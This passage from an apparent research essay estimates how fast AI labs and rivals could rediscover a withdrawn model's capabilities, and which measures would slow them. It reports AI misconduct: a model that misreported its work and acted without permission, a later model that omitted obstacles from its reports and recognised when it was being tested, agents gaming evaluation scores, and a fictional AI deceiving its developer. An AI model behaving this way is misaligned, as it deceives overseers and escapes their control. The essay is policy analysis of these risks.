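After a rollback, the laboratory also keeps part of the execution. If the restored checkpoint already contains 200 of the 250 units of training, a laboratory with the list needs only 70 units to get back to where it was, while a rival with the same list needs 270. Epoch AI assumed that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 and closely related models took between 1 and 30 per cent as much computing as training the models they were built on. A laboratory that rolled back to just before such a stage would need comparatively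 little computing to repeat it.

### What laboratories spend on search

Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares an earlier estimate for OpenAI with figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public. The last column of the table is calculated from the shares.

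| Company | Period | Spending on research and development computing | Share for final runs | Other spending per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

A follower with the complete recipe could save at most 77 to 90 per cent of the computing bill, which is the share spent on everything except the final runs. The actual saving would be smaller, because besides search that share covers basic research, models that the companies never released, and synthetic data (training text written by other models). A follower with only the instructions for making the data would have to pay to generate it again. If a quarter of OpenAI's spending outside the final runs went on work that a follower must repeat, the most a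 follower could save would fall from 90 to 68 per cent.

The OpenAI figure also rests on some large assumptions. According to press reports, the company spent $3 billion on training computing in 2024 and a further $1 billion on research computing, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took that to mean two years and so counted $2 billion for research. Assuming three years would have raised the total from $5 billion to $6 billion and lowered the share of final runs to about 8 per cent. Most of the spending on final runs comes from GPT-4.5, whose cost Epoch AI estimated from the likely size of the cluster, the length of the run and the price of chips. The middle of each range gives about $390 million for that model.

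Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, so more recent figures would help. Anthropic's IPO filing covers the first half of 2026 but doesn't separate training from research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and the company's internal use of Claude together took at least 66 per cent of a computing bill of almost $9 billion.

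Cottier's rough estimates for single projects give search a smaller share. Everything but the final run accounts for 76 per cent of the total cost for GPT-3 and 72 per cent for OPT-175B. Meta had OpenAI's GPT-3 paper to work from when it built OPT-175B, but apparently still spent most of its money on things other than the final run. Before a final run, a laboratory has to spend money getting a known method to work on its own chips, and a description of the method removes only some of that cost.

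Followers should in principle need less search than leaders. Denain and Wu give reasons including published papers, rumours, distillation, and simply learning that something is possible and concentrating on it. MiniMax fits this prediction, having spent 64 per cent less than OpenAI on other work for each dollar of final training. But Z.ai spent only 24 per cent less, which is within the margin of error. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on its video models. Without their final runs, final training's share of the total drops from 22.6 to 12.2 per cent, though the lower figure is an underestimate because Denain and Wu could not also remove the research behind those models.

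Three companies are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a follower's search spending is ambiguous. Z.ai may have gained little from OpenAI's example, or it may have gained a lot and spent the savings on its own ideas.

The final training run can take much of a project's time even when it accounts for only a tenth of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5's final run took 90 to 165 days. A follower who knew every detail of the method would still have to wait that long, unless it had more or faster chips. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 took less than two weeks once V3-Base existed. So the same list of findings could save a laboratory most of the delay after one rollback and very little after another, depending on which stage of training it has to repeat.

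### How many experiments an automated run keeps

Laboratories don't publish how many of their experiments succeed, but counts are available for several smaller automated runs. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes one by Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who was then working independently. His program, autoresearch, had an AI agent change the training code of a small language model, test the result and repeat. In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11 per cent faster. Garry's List, a blog, gives the counts for two other autoresearch runs.

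Anthropic has tried something similar on safety problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents try to fix ten faults in small AI models, including deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The agents proposed 1,601 training methods in all, and the winner for each fault was the best of roughly 150. In a separate trial on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, an agent based on the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours and again ended with one winner.

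| Automated run | Tested | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch, two days | 700 | 20 | 2.9% |
| Autoresearch, eight chips | 276 | 29 | 10.5% |
| Autoresearch, short run | 83 | 15 | 18% |
| Anthropic's agents, per fault | about 150 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Anthropic's agent, Opus 4.8 checkpoint | over 50 | 1 | under 2% |

The rows measure different things. Autoresearch keeps every change that improves the current model, so its gains add up, while Anthropic's agents were searching for the single best method. Many of the losing methods also helped, and the winner usually built on some of them. The shorter autoresearch runs probably kept more because easy improvements come first.

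If each experiment uses the same amount of computing and the follower checks every kept change once, the list saves 82 to 99 per cent of the search. Anthropic's small models are at the upper end. Each method trained for about half an hour on one chip, so finding one winner took around 75 chip-hours of training, while training that winner again takes half an hour. Combining these success rates with the companies' spending suggests that a follower with the full list would save 63 to 90 per cent of all computing. This is a crude upper estimate, since it applies success rates from small experiments to whole companies and counts everything outside the final run as search.

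Some experiments also use more computing than others, which a count of experiments doesn't show. Karpathy expects the leading laboratories to have agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". The ideas that survive therefore use more computing than the ones that fail. In the invented run, suppose each of the 20 kept changes also went through a 20-unit test on a larger model. The full run would then take 1,650 units. A follower who repeats those tests would use 670 units and save 59 per cent, compared with 78 per cent without the larger tests.

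Skipping them would often be unwise. If one worthless change in a hundred passes its test by luck, 1,000 experiments produce about ten apparent gains that aren't real. Chen and colleagues warn that their winning scores are similarly biased upwards, because each is the highest of many noisy measurements. Of the 39 methods they flagged as cheating, 26 involved agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

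A real gain may also disappear in a new setting. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine agents to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent in five days, with 800 hours of agent work and at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming, but another worked on mathematics and not programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it gained half a point, which could easily have been chance.

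This gives the laboratory that rolled back an advantage over its rivals. It can apply the listed changes to the same checkpoint, with the same code and data, where they worked before. A rival has a different model, on which some of the changes may do nothing.

### When naming the approach saves little

Naming the family saves 64 per cent in the invented run because the follower would otherwise have tested all 1,000 candidates. Current agents search more narrowly. On the problem of models agreeing with users, Chen and colleagues found that 98 per cent of the methods agents proposed trained the model on better answers that it had written itself. On power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The agents had read the same literature and followed its most common methods.

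If a follower's agents would put 95 per cent of their experiments into the right family of approaches anyway, naming it saves them only the other 50 tests, or 4 per cent of the full cost. But the agents might never find a successful approach that lies outside the dominant literature, and in that case naming it could be worth as much as the whole search.

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from experienced human researchers' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. But in the earlier experiment, Wen and colleagues found that giving each agent a different broad direction made progress much faster, because agents without one soon crowded into a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own answers. In both experiments, the directions were suggestions that might not work. Knowing the direction after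 a rollback is more valuable because somebody has already succeeded with it.

In a later round of autoresearch, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, where every record comes with working code. The agent adopted some of the speedrun's changes to the model's design, along with a good deal of tuning, and training time fell from 1.8 to 1.65 hours. He didn't run the same round without the suggestion, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from it.

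### One insight or many small gains

If one of the 1,000 changes produced the whole improvement, a follower who knows which one needs 251 units and saves 80 per cent. If 300 changes were useful, a follower who checks each of them separately needs 550 units and saves 56 per cent. The difference grows if the laboratory has lost its logs, because people can remember one insight but not 300 settings.

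Remembering part of a long list saves little. Suppose the staff remember 5 of the 20 changes. If they stop at those 5, they spend 255 units but get only part of the improvement. To find the other 15, they have to search the 995 remaining candidates, which brings the total back to 1,250 units, though they get the first 5 gains sooner.

Remembering only some of the changes may be acceptable when each gain is small. Karpathy's 20 changes cut training time by an average of about 0.6 per cent each, so forgetting one hardly matters, and forgetting half would still leave a speed-up of almost 6 per cent. But a capability may appear only when most parts of a method are in place. If a method has ten parts that depend on each other, remembering five could be almost useless.

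The staff may also never have understood the method. They can still repeat it and save 78 per cent of the cost if they have the code and logs, but they save nothing if they know only that it worked. Wen and colleagues say that their agents' ideas have so far been understandable, and that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect the ideas to become harder to understand if laboratories reward agents only for results.

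Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper about its method before training. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected any paper that left out a detail needed to repeat the work. These papers help people supervise the agents, but they also explain how to reproduce each method, and a person who has read one may remember the main idea after the file is gone. Sometimes there is very little to remember. The winning solution for the Opus 4.8 checkpoint was a set of about 2,400 training examples, made from simple templates and public data. The checkpoint trained on them scored 65 per cent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training.

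### What recorded failures are worth

In the invented run, a list of the 980 failures is as useful as a list of the 20 successes if the follower starts from the same 1,000 candidates, because crossing off the failures leaves the successes. In practice, a follower writes its own list of candidates. If that list contains the same 20 good changes and 980 bad ones, and 60 per cent of the bad ones appear in the old log, the follower can skip 588 experiments. It then uses 662 units, a saving of 47 per cent, even though it was not told which changes work.

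Human researchers seldom publish lists of what failed. Wen and colleagues point out that automated researchers record every negative result by default, and that these logs can spare the next researcher the same failures and serve as training data for later agents. For example, an agent that posted a report on GitHub under the account karpathy began by applying the improvements recorded in an earlier session, then spent most of the night on new ideas. Its report includes a section on dead ends for whoever comes next.

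Evidence on how much shared records help is limited. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where the five agents read one another's results, the agents closed 17 per cent of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23. Removing the survey of earlier research lowered the result from 29 to 21 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so luck could explain much of the difference. The forum also contained both successes and failures, and nobody seems to have measured the effect of giving agents only the failures.

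A recorded failure can also be wrong, or true only under the conditions of that trial. A log of only DeepSeek's small-model trials, for example, would have steered a follower away from the method that produced R1. Autoresearch has a similar weakness because it improves one piece of code along a single path, so a change that failed on the first morning might help after a dozen other changes. A careful follower would therefore move recorded failures to the end of its list of ideas to try instead of deleting them. This still saves most of the search if enough of the untried ideas work.

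### What imitation costs in other industries

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) measured what it costs to follow a known success, using figures on 48 new products from American firms in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitating a product cost about 35 per cent less than the original innovation and took about 30 per cent less time.

This is far below the 78 per cent in the invented run, probably in large part because the imitators had to repeat more of the spending. Mansfield and his colleagues counted everything from applied research to factories, equipment and the start of manufacturing and marketing, most of which is execution. An AI developer rents or already owns the computers for its final run, and its product is a file. Because search makes up three-quarters or more of its computing costs, a developer that has the recipe should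 be able to save a larger share than a chemical company.

Imitation costs also varied widely around the averages. In about half the cases, imitation cost either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent as much as innovation. In about one case in seven it cost at least as much, often because the innovator had specialised experience that its rivals lacked. An AI laboratory's rivals can lack such experience too, but the laboratory itself usually keeps it after a rollback, so the industrial average is a better guide to the rivals' costs than to the laboratory's own.

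The industrial imitators could also buy the product and take it apart, which rivals can't do with an AI model that its developer withdrew before release. But patents raised imitation costs by a median of about 11 per cent, and a laboratory repeating its own work doesn't have to avoid infringing its own patents.

When drug companies race to develop similar drugs, the later ones can easily be mistaken for imitations. A follow-on drug works in much the same way as the first drug in its class. In the 1970s, the first drug typically had about ten years before a competitor arrived. By the early 2000s it had about two and a half, which might suggest that companies had become very quick at copying.

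*Competitiveness in Follow-on Drug R&D* (DiMasi and Faden, 2011) found that many follow-on drugs were in development before regulators approved the first one. A company could hardly have waited for that approval, since testing a drug in patients usually takes longer than two and a half years. The approval may have encouraged competitors, but it came too late to save them much search. They also had to pay for their own clinical trials, an execution cost that knowing of a rival's success doesn't remove.

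The same applies to an AI laboratory that matches a rival within a few months. If it had already run 600 of the 1,000 experiments when the news arrived, even the complete list could save it at most the remaining 400, or 32 per cent of the full cost. An observer who saw only the short gap between the two announcements would think the news had saved far more.

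## Limiting rediscovery after a rollback

How long a rollback lasts depends on what followers know about the withdrawn model and how much computing power they have to act on that knowledge. Laboratories and governments can try to limit both. A decision OpenAI made in September 2026 shows how much information can become public when a company holds a model back, and how much the company keeps private.

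### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help. But it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of whether a model does what people want. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it carried on with tasks without asking for permission. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

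OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had it, so this was not a full rollback. It also planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model (the product of the long first stage of training), according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, which also relays the Journal's reporting. OpenAI therefore kept its knowledge and, if it followed that plan, much of the training it had already paid for.

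Fifty days later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to 24 Chasa, OpenAI had already paused training of its newest models when it shelved GPT-6.1, though it said the pause didn't affect that model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had only recently resumed training when GPT-6.2 came out, after cutting off the models' internet access. It is unclear whether OpenAI built GPT-6.2 on GPT-6.1's base model, or whether GPT-6.2 matches GPT-6.1 at everything it did well, so the 50 days don't measure how long rediscovery takes. But they do show that a company can hold back one model without delaying the next for long.

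### How a success becomes known

When OpenAI explained why it had shelved GPT-6.1, it also told its rivals that a model could work unaided for longer than the ones they could buy. Any laboratory that announces a rollback has this problem, but how much it reveals depends on the reason it gives. Rivals learn very little if it says the model flattered users, but they learn what to aim for if it says the model was too good at breaking into computers. A laboratory can keep quiet only if few people have used the model, because customers notice when a model disappears.

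Rivals can learn from benchmark scores how large an improvement is possible, and safety reports often include these scores. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes a test from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2, in which models tried to exploit recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A rival who reads this learns that a gain of 22 percentage points is achievable. Outside testers also learn what improvements are possible, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that at least four organisations tested GPT-6.2.

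A company could report that a model had crossed a danger threshold without publishing the scores. Rivals would learn less, but the risk would be harder for others to judge.

Staff also talk, and some change jobs. Cottier suspects that news sometimes leaks between people at different laboratories, and at least two developers told him informally that it does. He also points to an article from early 2020 that seems to describe DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, or preliminary work on it, 11 months before OpenAI announced it. But leaks don't always persuade people. The person who left OpenAI for a competitor before o1 came out knew about the Strawberry models and didn't think much of them, though published scores might have changed that person's mind.

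### What a laboratory can do by itself

Each available measure acts on something different, and most of them slow some followers much more than others.

| Measure | What it acts on | Whom it slows most |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the success secret | Existence knowledge | Rivals |
| Splitting knowledge among staff | Recipe and hands-on skill | Rivals who hire former staff |
| Sealing or deleting logs | Recipe | The laboratory itself, and thieves |
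| Withholding findings from the older model | Whatever the model would otherwise learn | The laboratory's automated research |
| Restricting research by agreement | The use of all four layers | Everyone who complies |
| Restricting computing | The cost of search and execution | Everyone who is short of chips |

**Secrecy.** Cottier concludes that without coordination, the most a single developer can do is keep even the existence of a model secret. OpenAI took a milder step with GPT-3 by delaying the paper and writing it to avoid hype. An OpenAI employee later said that the delay was only months and "doesn't really count". A delay of that length might matter after a rollback, because the second attempt may itself take only months. But secrecy doesn't slow the laboratory's own staff, who already know that the capability is achievable.

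Secrecy also weakens as other groups publish partial results and tools that fill the gaps, which Cottier calls a "diffusion cascade". He therefore thinks a developer that wants to slow its followers should also protect its training software, data sets and details of how it spreads training over many chips. These precautions protect the method, so they still help after others learn that the capability is achievable.

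**Splitting knowledge.** If four teams each know 5 of the 20 useful changes in a method, an employee who leaves can take only a quarter of them to a rival. Groves divided knowledge within the Manhattan Project this way. Inside Los Alamos, however, scientists, including the Soviet spy Fuchs, discussed the work fairly freely because they needed one another's results. Splitting also gives little protection if a single insight produced most of the gain, since anyone who knows it can take most of the gain to a rival.

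A laboratory has to split the knowledge before the run, because it can't make people forget afterwards. This is easier with AI agents, since the laboratory can give each agent only the information its task requires. But the people and monitoring systems that oversee the agents still have access to everything.

**Sealing or deleting logs.** Deleting logs removes the most detailed copy of the recipe, unless other copies survive in backups or monitoring records. It also destroys evidence that a laboratory needs if it suspects the withdrawn model of undermining its research. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2, as thezvi quotes it, warns that a research model could alter test results, introduce vulnerabilities into research software or mislead researchers about its experiments.

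Sealing the logs is therefore usually the better choice. The laboratory could encrypt them and give access to investigators but not to the people and agents who work on capabilities. The seal should also cover failed experiments, because a model that can find out why they failed could turn some of them into working methods. OpenAI tests this skill by giving a model the code and logs from failed research experiments and asking it to find the cause. Whoever can unseal the logs may do so when a competitor catches up, but an outside body could hold one of the keys to make that harder.

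**Withholding findings from the older model.** A laboratory can try to keep a restored checkpoint from learning about the later run by removing the findings from its files and disconnecting it from the internet. OpenAI has shown that a leading company can cut off its models' internet access, though it did so after security incidents.

It is harder to stop the staff from giving hints. A researcher who knows what worked will tend to assign promising experiments, and the agent can infer something even from the choice of problem. Withholding findings is also less useful when the restored model is stronger, because a strong agent hardly needs the hint. thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement on OpenAI's NanoGPT test, which resembles the speedrun benchmark, as "a huge jump". If a laboratory rolls back to a model that strong, withholding the old findings may delay rediscovery less than it would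 have with the agents of 2025.

### If the know-how is already widespread

All these measures assume that few people know the method behind the withdrawn model. But some argue that much of the know-how for general AI, meaning AI that can act and develop new technology by itself, is already widespread.

The argument is that AI techniques are usually simple once somebody has found them, and that the range of plausible designs has narrowed. For instance, to keep a model coherent over a very long task, a developer might combine summaries of earlier work, searchable notes, longer training tasks, and a system for managing plans. Competent engineers in many countries know about all of these. Most of them lack only the computing power, which keeps getting cheaper, and the intention to use it. If this is right, others will follow soon after the first success even without stealing anything, and theft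 or leaks will only make them faster.

The argument is persuasive about the ingredients, but researchers who know them must still search for the details that make them work. Its proponents can accept that, since they expect experiments to supply the details. The speed of rediscovery after a rollback then depends mainly on how long those experiments take, and the speedrun agents often failed even when they had a description of the answer. It is also easy to remember the ideas that later worked and forget the equally plausible ones that didn't.

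If the argument is right, though, knowing that a capability is achievable matters more. Many groups may then be where Moonshot was before o1, with the idea but no push to act on it. Deleting one laboratory's logs does little to slow such groups, while news of a success could get several of them started.

### Restricting research by agreement

In 1939, Leo Szilard asked colleagues abroad to stop publishing on fission. By the usual account, Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused and published its results. Szilard had more success in 1940, when he persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold their finding that very pure graphite would suit a reactor. The Germans had only Walther Bothe's mistaken measurement of graphite and turned to heavy water, which may have delayed them by years. But as more American physicists stopped publishing, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed the missing papers and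 inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb.

Current proposals for AI go further than staying silent about what is achievable. Under a draft treaty published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Companies have proposed less. In the weeks before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, it and Anthropic urged the industry to slow development of the most advanced models and said they would limit their own pace, according to Reporter.gr.

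An agreement can stop people from using knowledge that nobody can erase. But it doesn't bind those who stay out, and inspectors would struggle to tell a forbidden small experiment from an ordinary one. People are also more tempted to cheat once somebody has succeeded, because they will start searching for a much smaller reward if they know that the capability is achievable. Governments would therefore find it easier to keep an agreement they made before the capability existed.

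### Restricting computing

Limits on computing don't remove any knowledge, but they slow down everyone who needs chips to use it, as a shortage of chips slowed most of GPT-3's followers. If computing is the only bottleneck,

delay = computing needed / computing available per day

The invented research run from the previous section shows how this combines with limits on knowledge. The last row is for a laboratory that restores a checkpoint from the final run, with 200 of the run's 250 units of training already done.

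| What the follower has | Units needed | Delay at 10 units a day | Delay at 5 units a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| News that it worked | 1,250 | 125 days | 250 days |
| The family of approaches | 450 | 45 days | 90 days |
| The list of 20 changes | 270 | 27 days | 54 days |
| The list and a late checkpoint | 70 | 7 days | 14 days |

Halving the computing power doubles every delay. If a government does this and the laboratory also keeps the list from a rival who knows the family of approaches, the rival needs 90 days instead of 27. The laboratory itself needs only two weeks even with half the computing power, so a rollback to a late checkpoint depends mostly on its willingness to wait.

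Governments can monitor large training runs more easily than ideas, because such runs need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity for weeks or months. But a limit set for the largest runs can miss a dangerous final stage of training if that stage is as short as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1.

A fixed limit also becomes less effective as chips and methods improve. If the computing needed falls by a constant factor each year, the limit stops a follower for

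years = log(computing needed now / computing allowed) / log(yearly factor)

Suppose a full repeat needs ten times the allowed computing, and that requirement falls threefold each year. The limit then holds for 2.1 years. A follower with the list of 20 changes needs only about a fifth as much computing, so the limit holds that follower back for about eight months.

### Is a rollback still worth it?

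Even when every finding remains available, a follower has to pay to repeat at least part of the training, and while it does so a government can watch for large training runs or negotiate. The laboratory also learns how the withdrawn model misbehaved and can use that knowledge to build tests and change the training before it tries again.

GPT-6.2's test results suggest that knowing a capability is achievable helps developers only to a limited extent. On most of OpenAI's alignment tests, GPT-6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, whereas GPT-6.1 had done worse. But GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, a fault similar to one that had kept GPT-6.1 from release. Infobae reports that OpenAI is still investigating the cause. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so good scores are weaker evidence that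 OpenAI has fixed the problem.

Rivals may rediscover the capability before the laboratory finishes the safety work that the rollback was meant to allow. Suppose five rivals work independently, each with a constant monthly chance of success and an average wait of 24 months. The first will succeed after 4.8 months on average. If news of the capability brings in four more rivals, that average falls to 2.7 months, even though no individual rival has become faster. If what they learn also halves each rival's wait, the average time to the first success falls to 1.3 months. A laboratory that needs a year to make its model safe would then gain very little from a rollback unless it could keep the success secret or governments restrained its rivals.

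"AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, describes a rollback that succeeds with government help. In its slowdown ending, the fictional company OpenBrain discovers that its research model, Agent-4, has been deceiving it. The company shuts Agent-4 down and returns to an older model. Its staff use what they learned about the deception to build new models whose reasoning people can read. They also rediscover many of Agent-4's improvements to AI methods, and within a few months they again have a model with superhuman abilities.

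The staff have to rediscover those improvements, so the authors seem to assume that people who have lost the details can find them again quickly. But OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing also rises from 20 to 50 per cent, because the US government makes its competitors give up most of theirs. In the invented run, the same increase would cut the search and training run from 45 days to 18 with no change in what the staff knew. The intervention also removes most of OpenBrain's American rivals, so the company can use more of its lead for safety work than a laboratory that rolled back alone.
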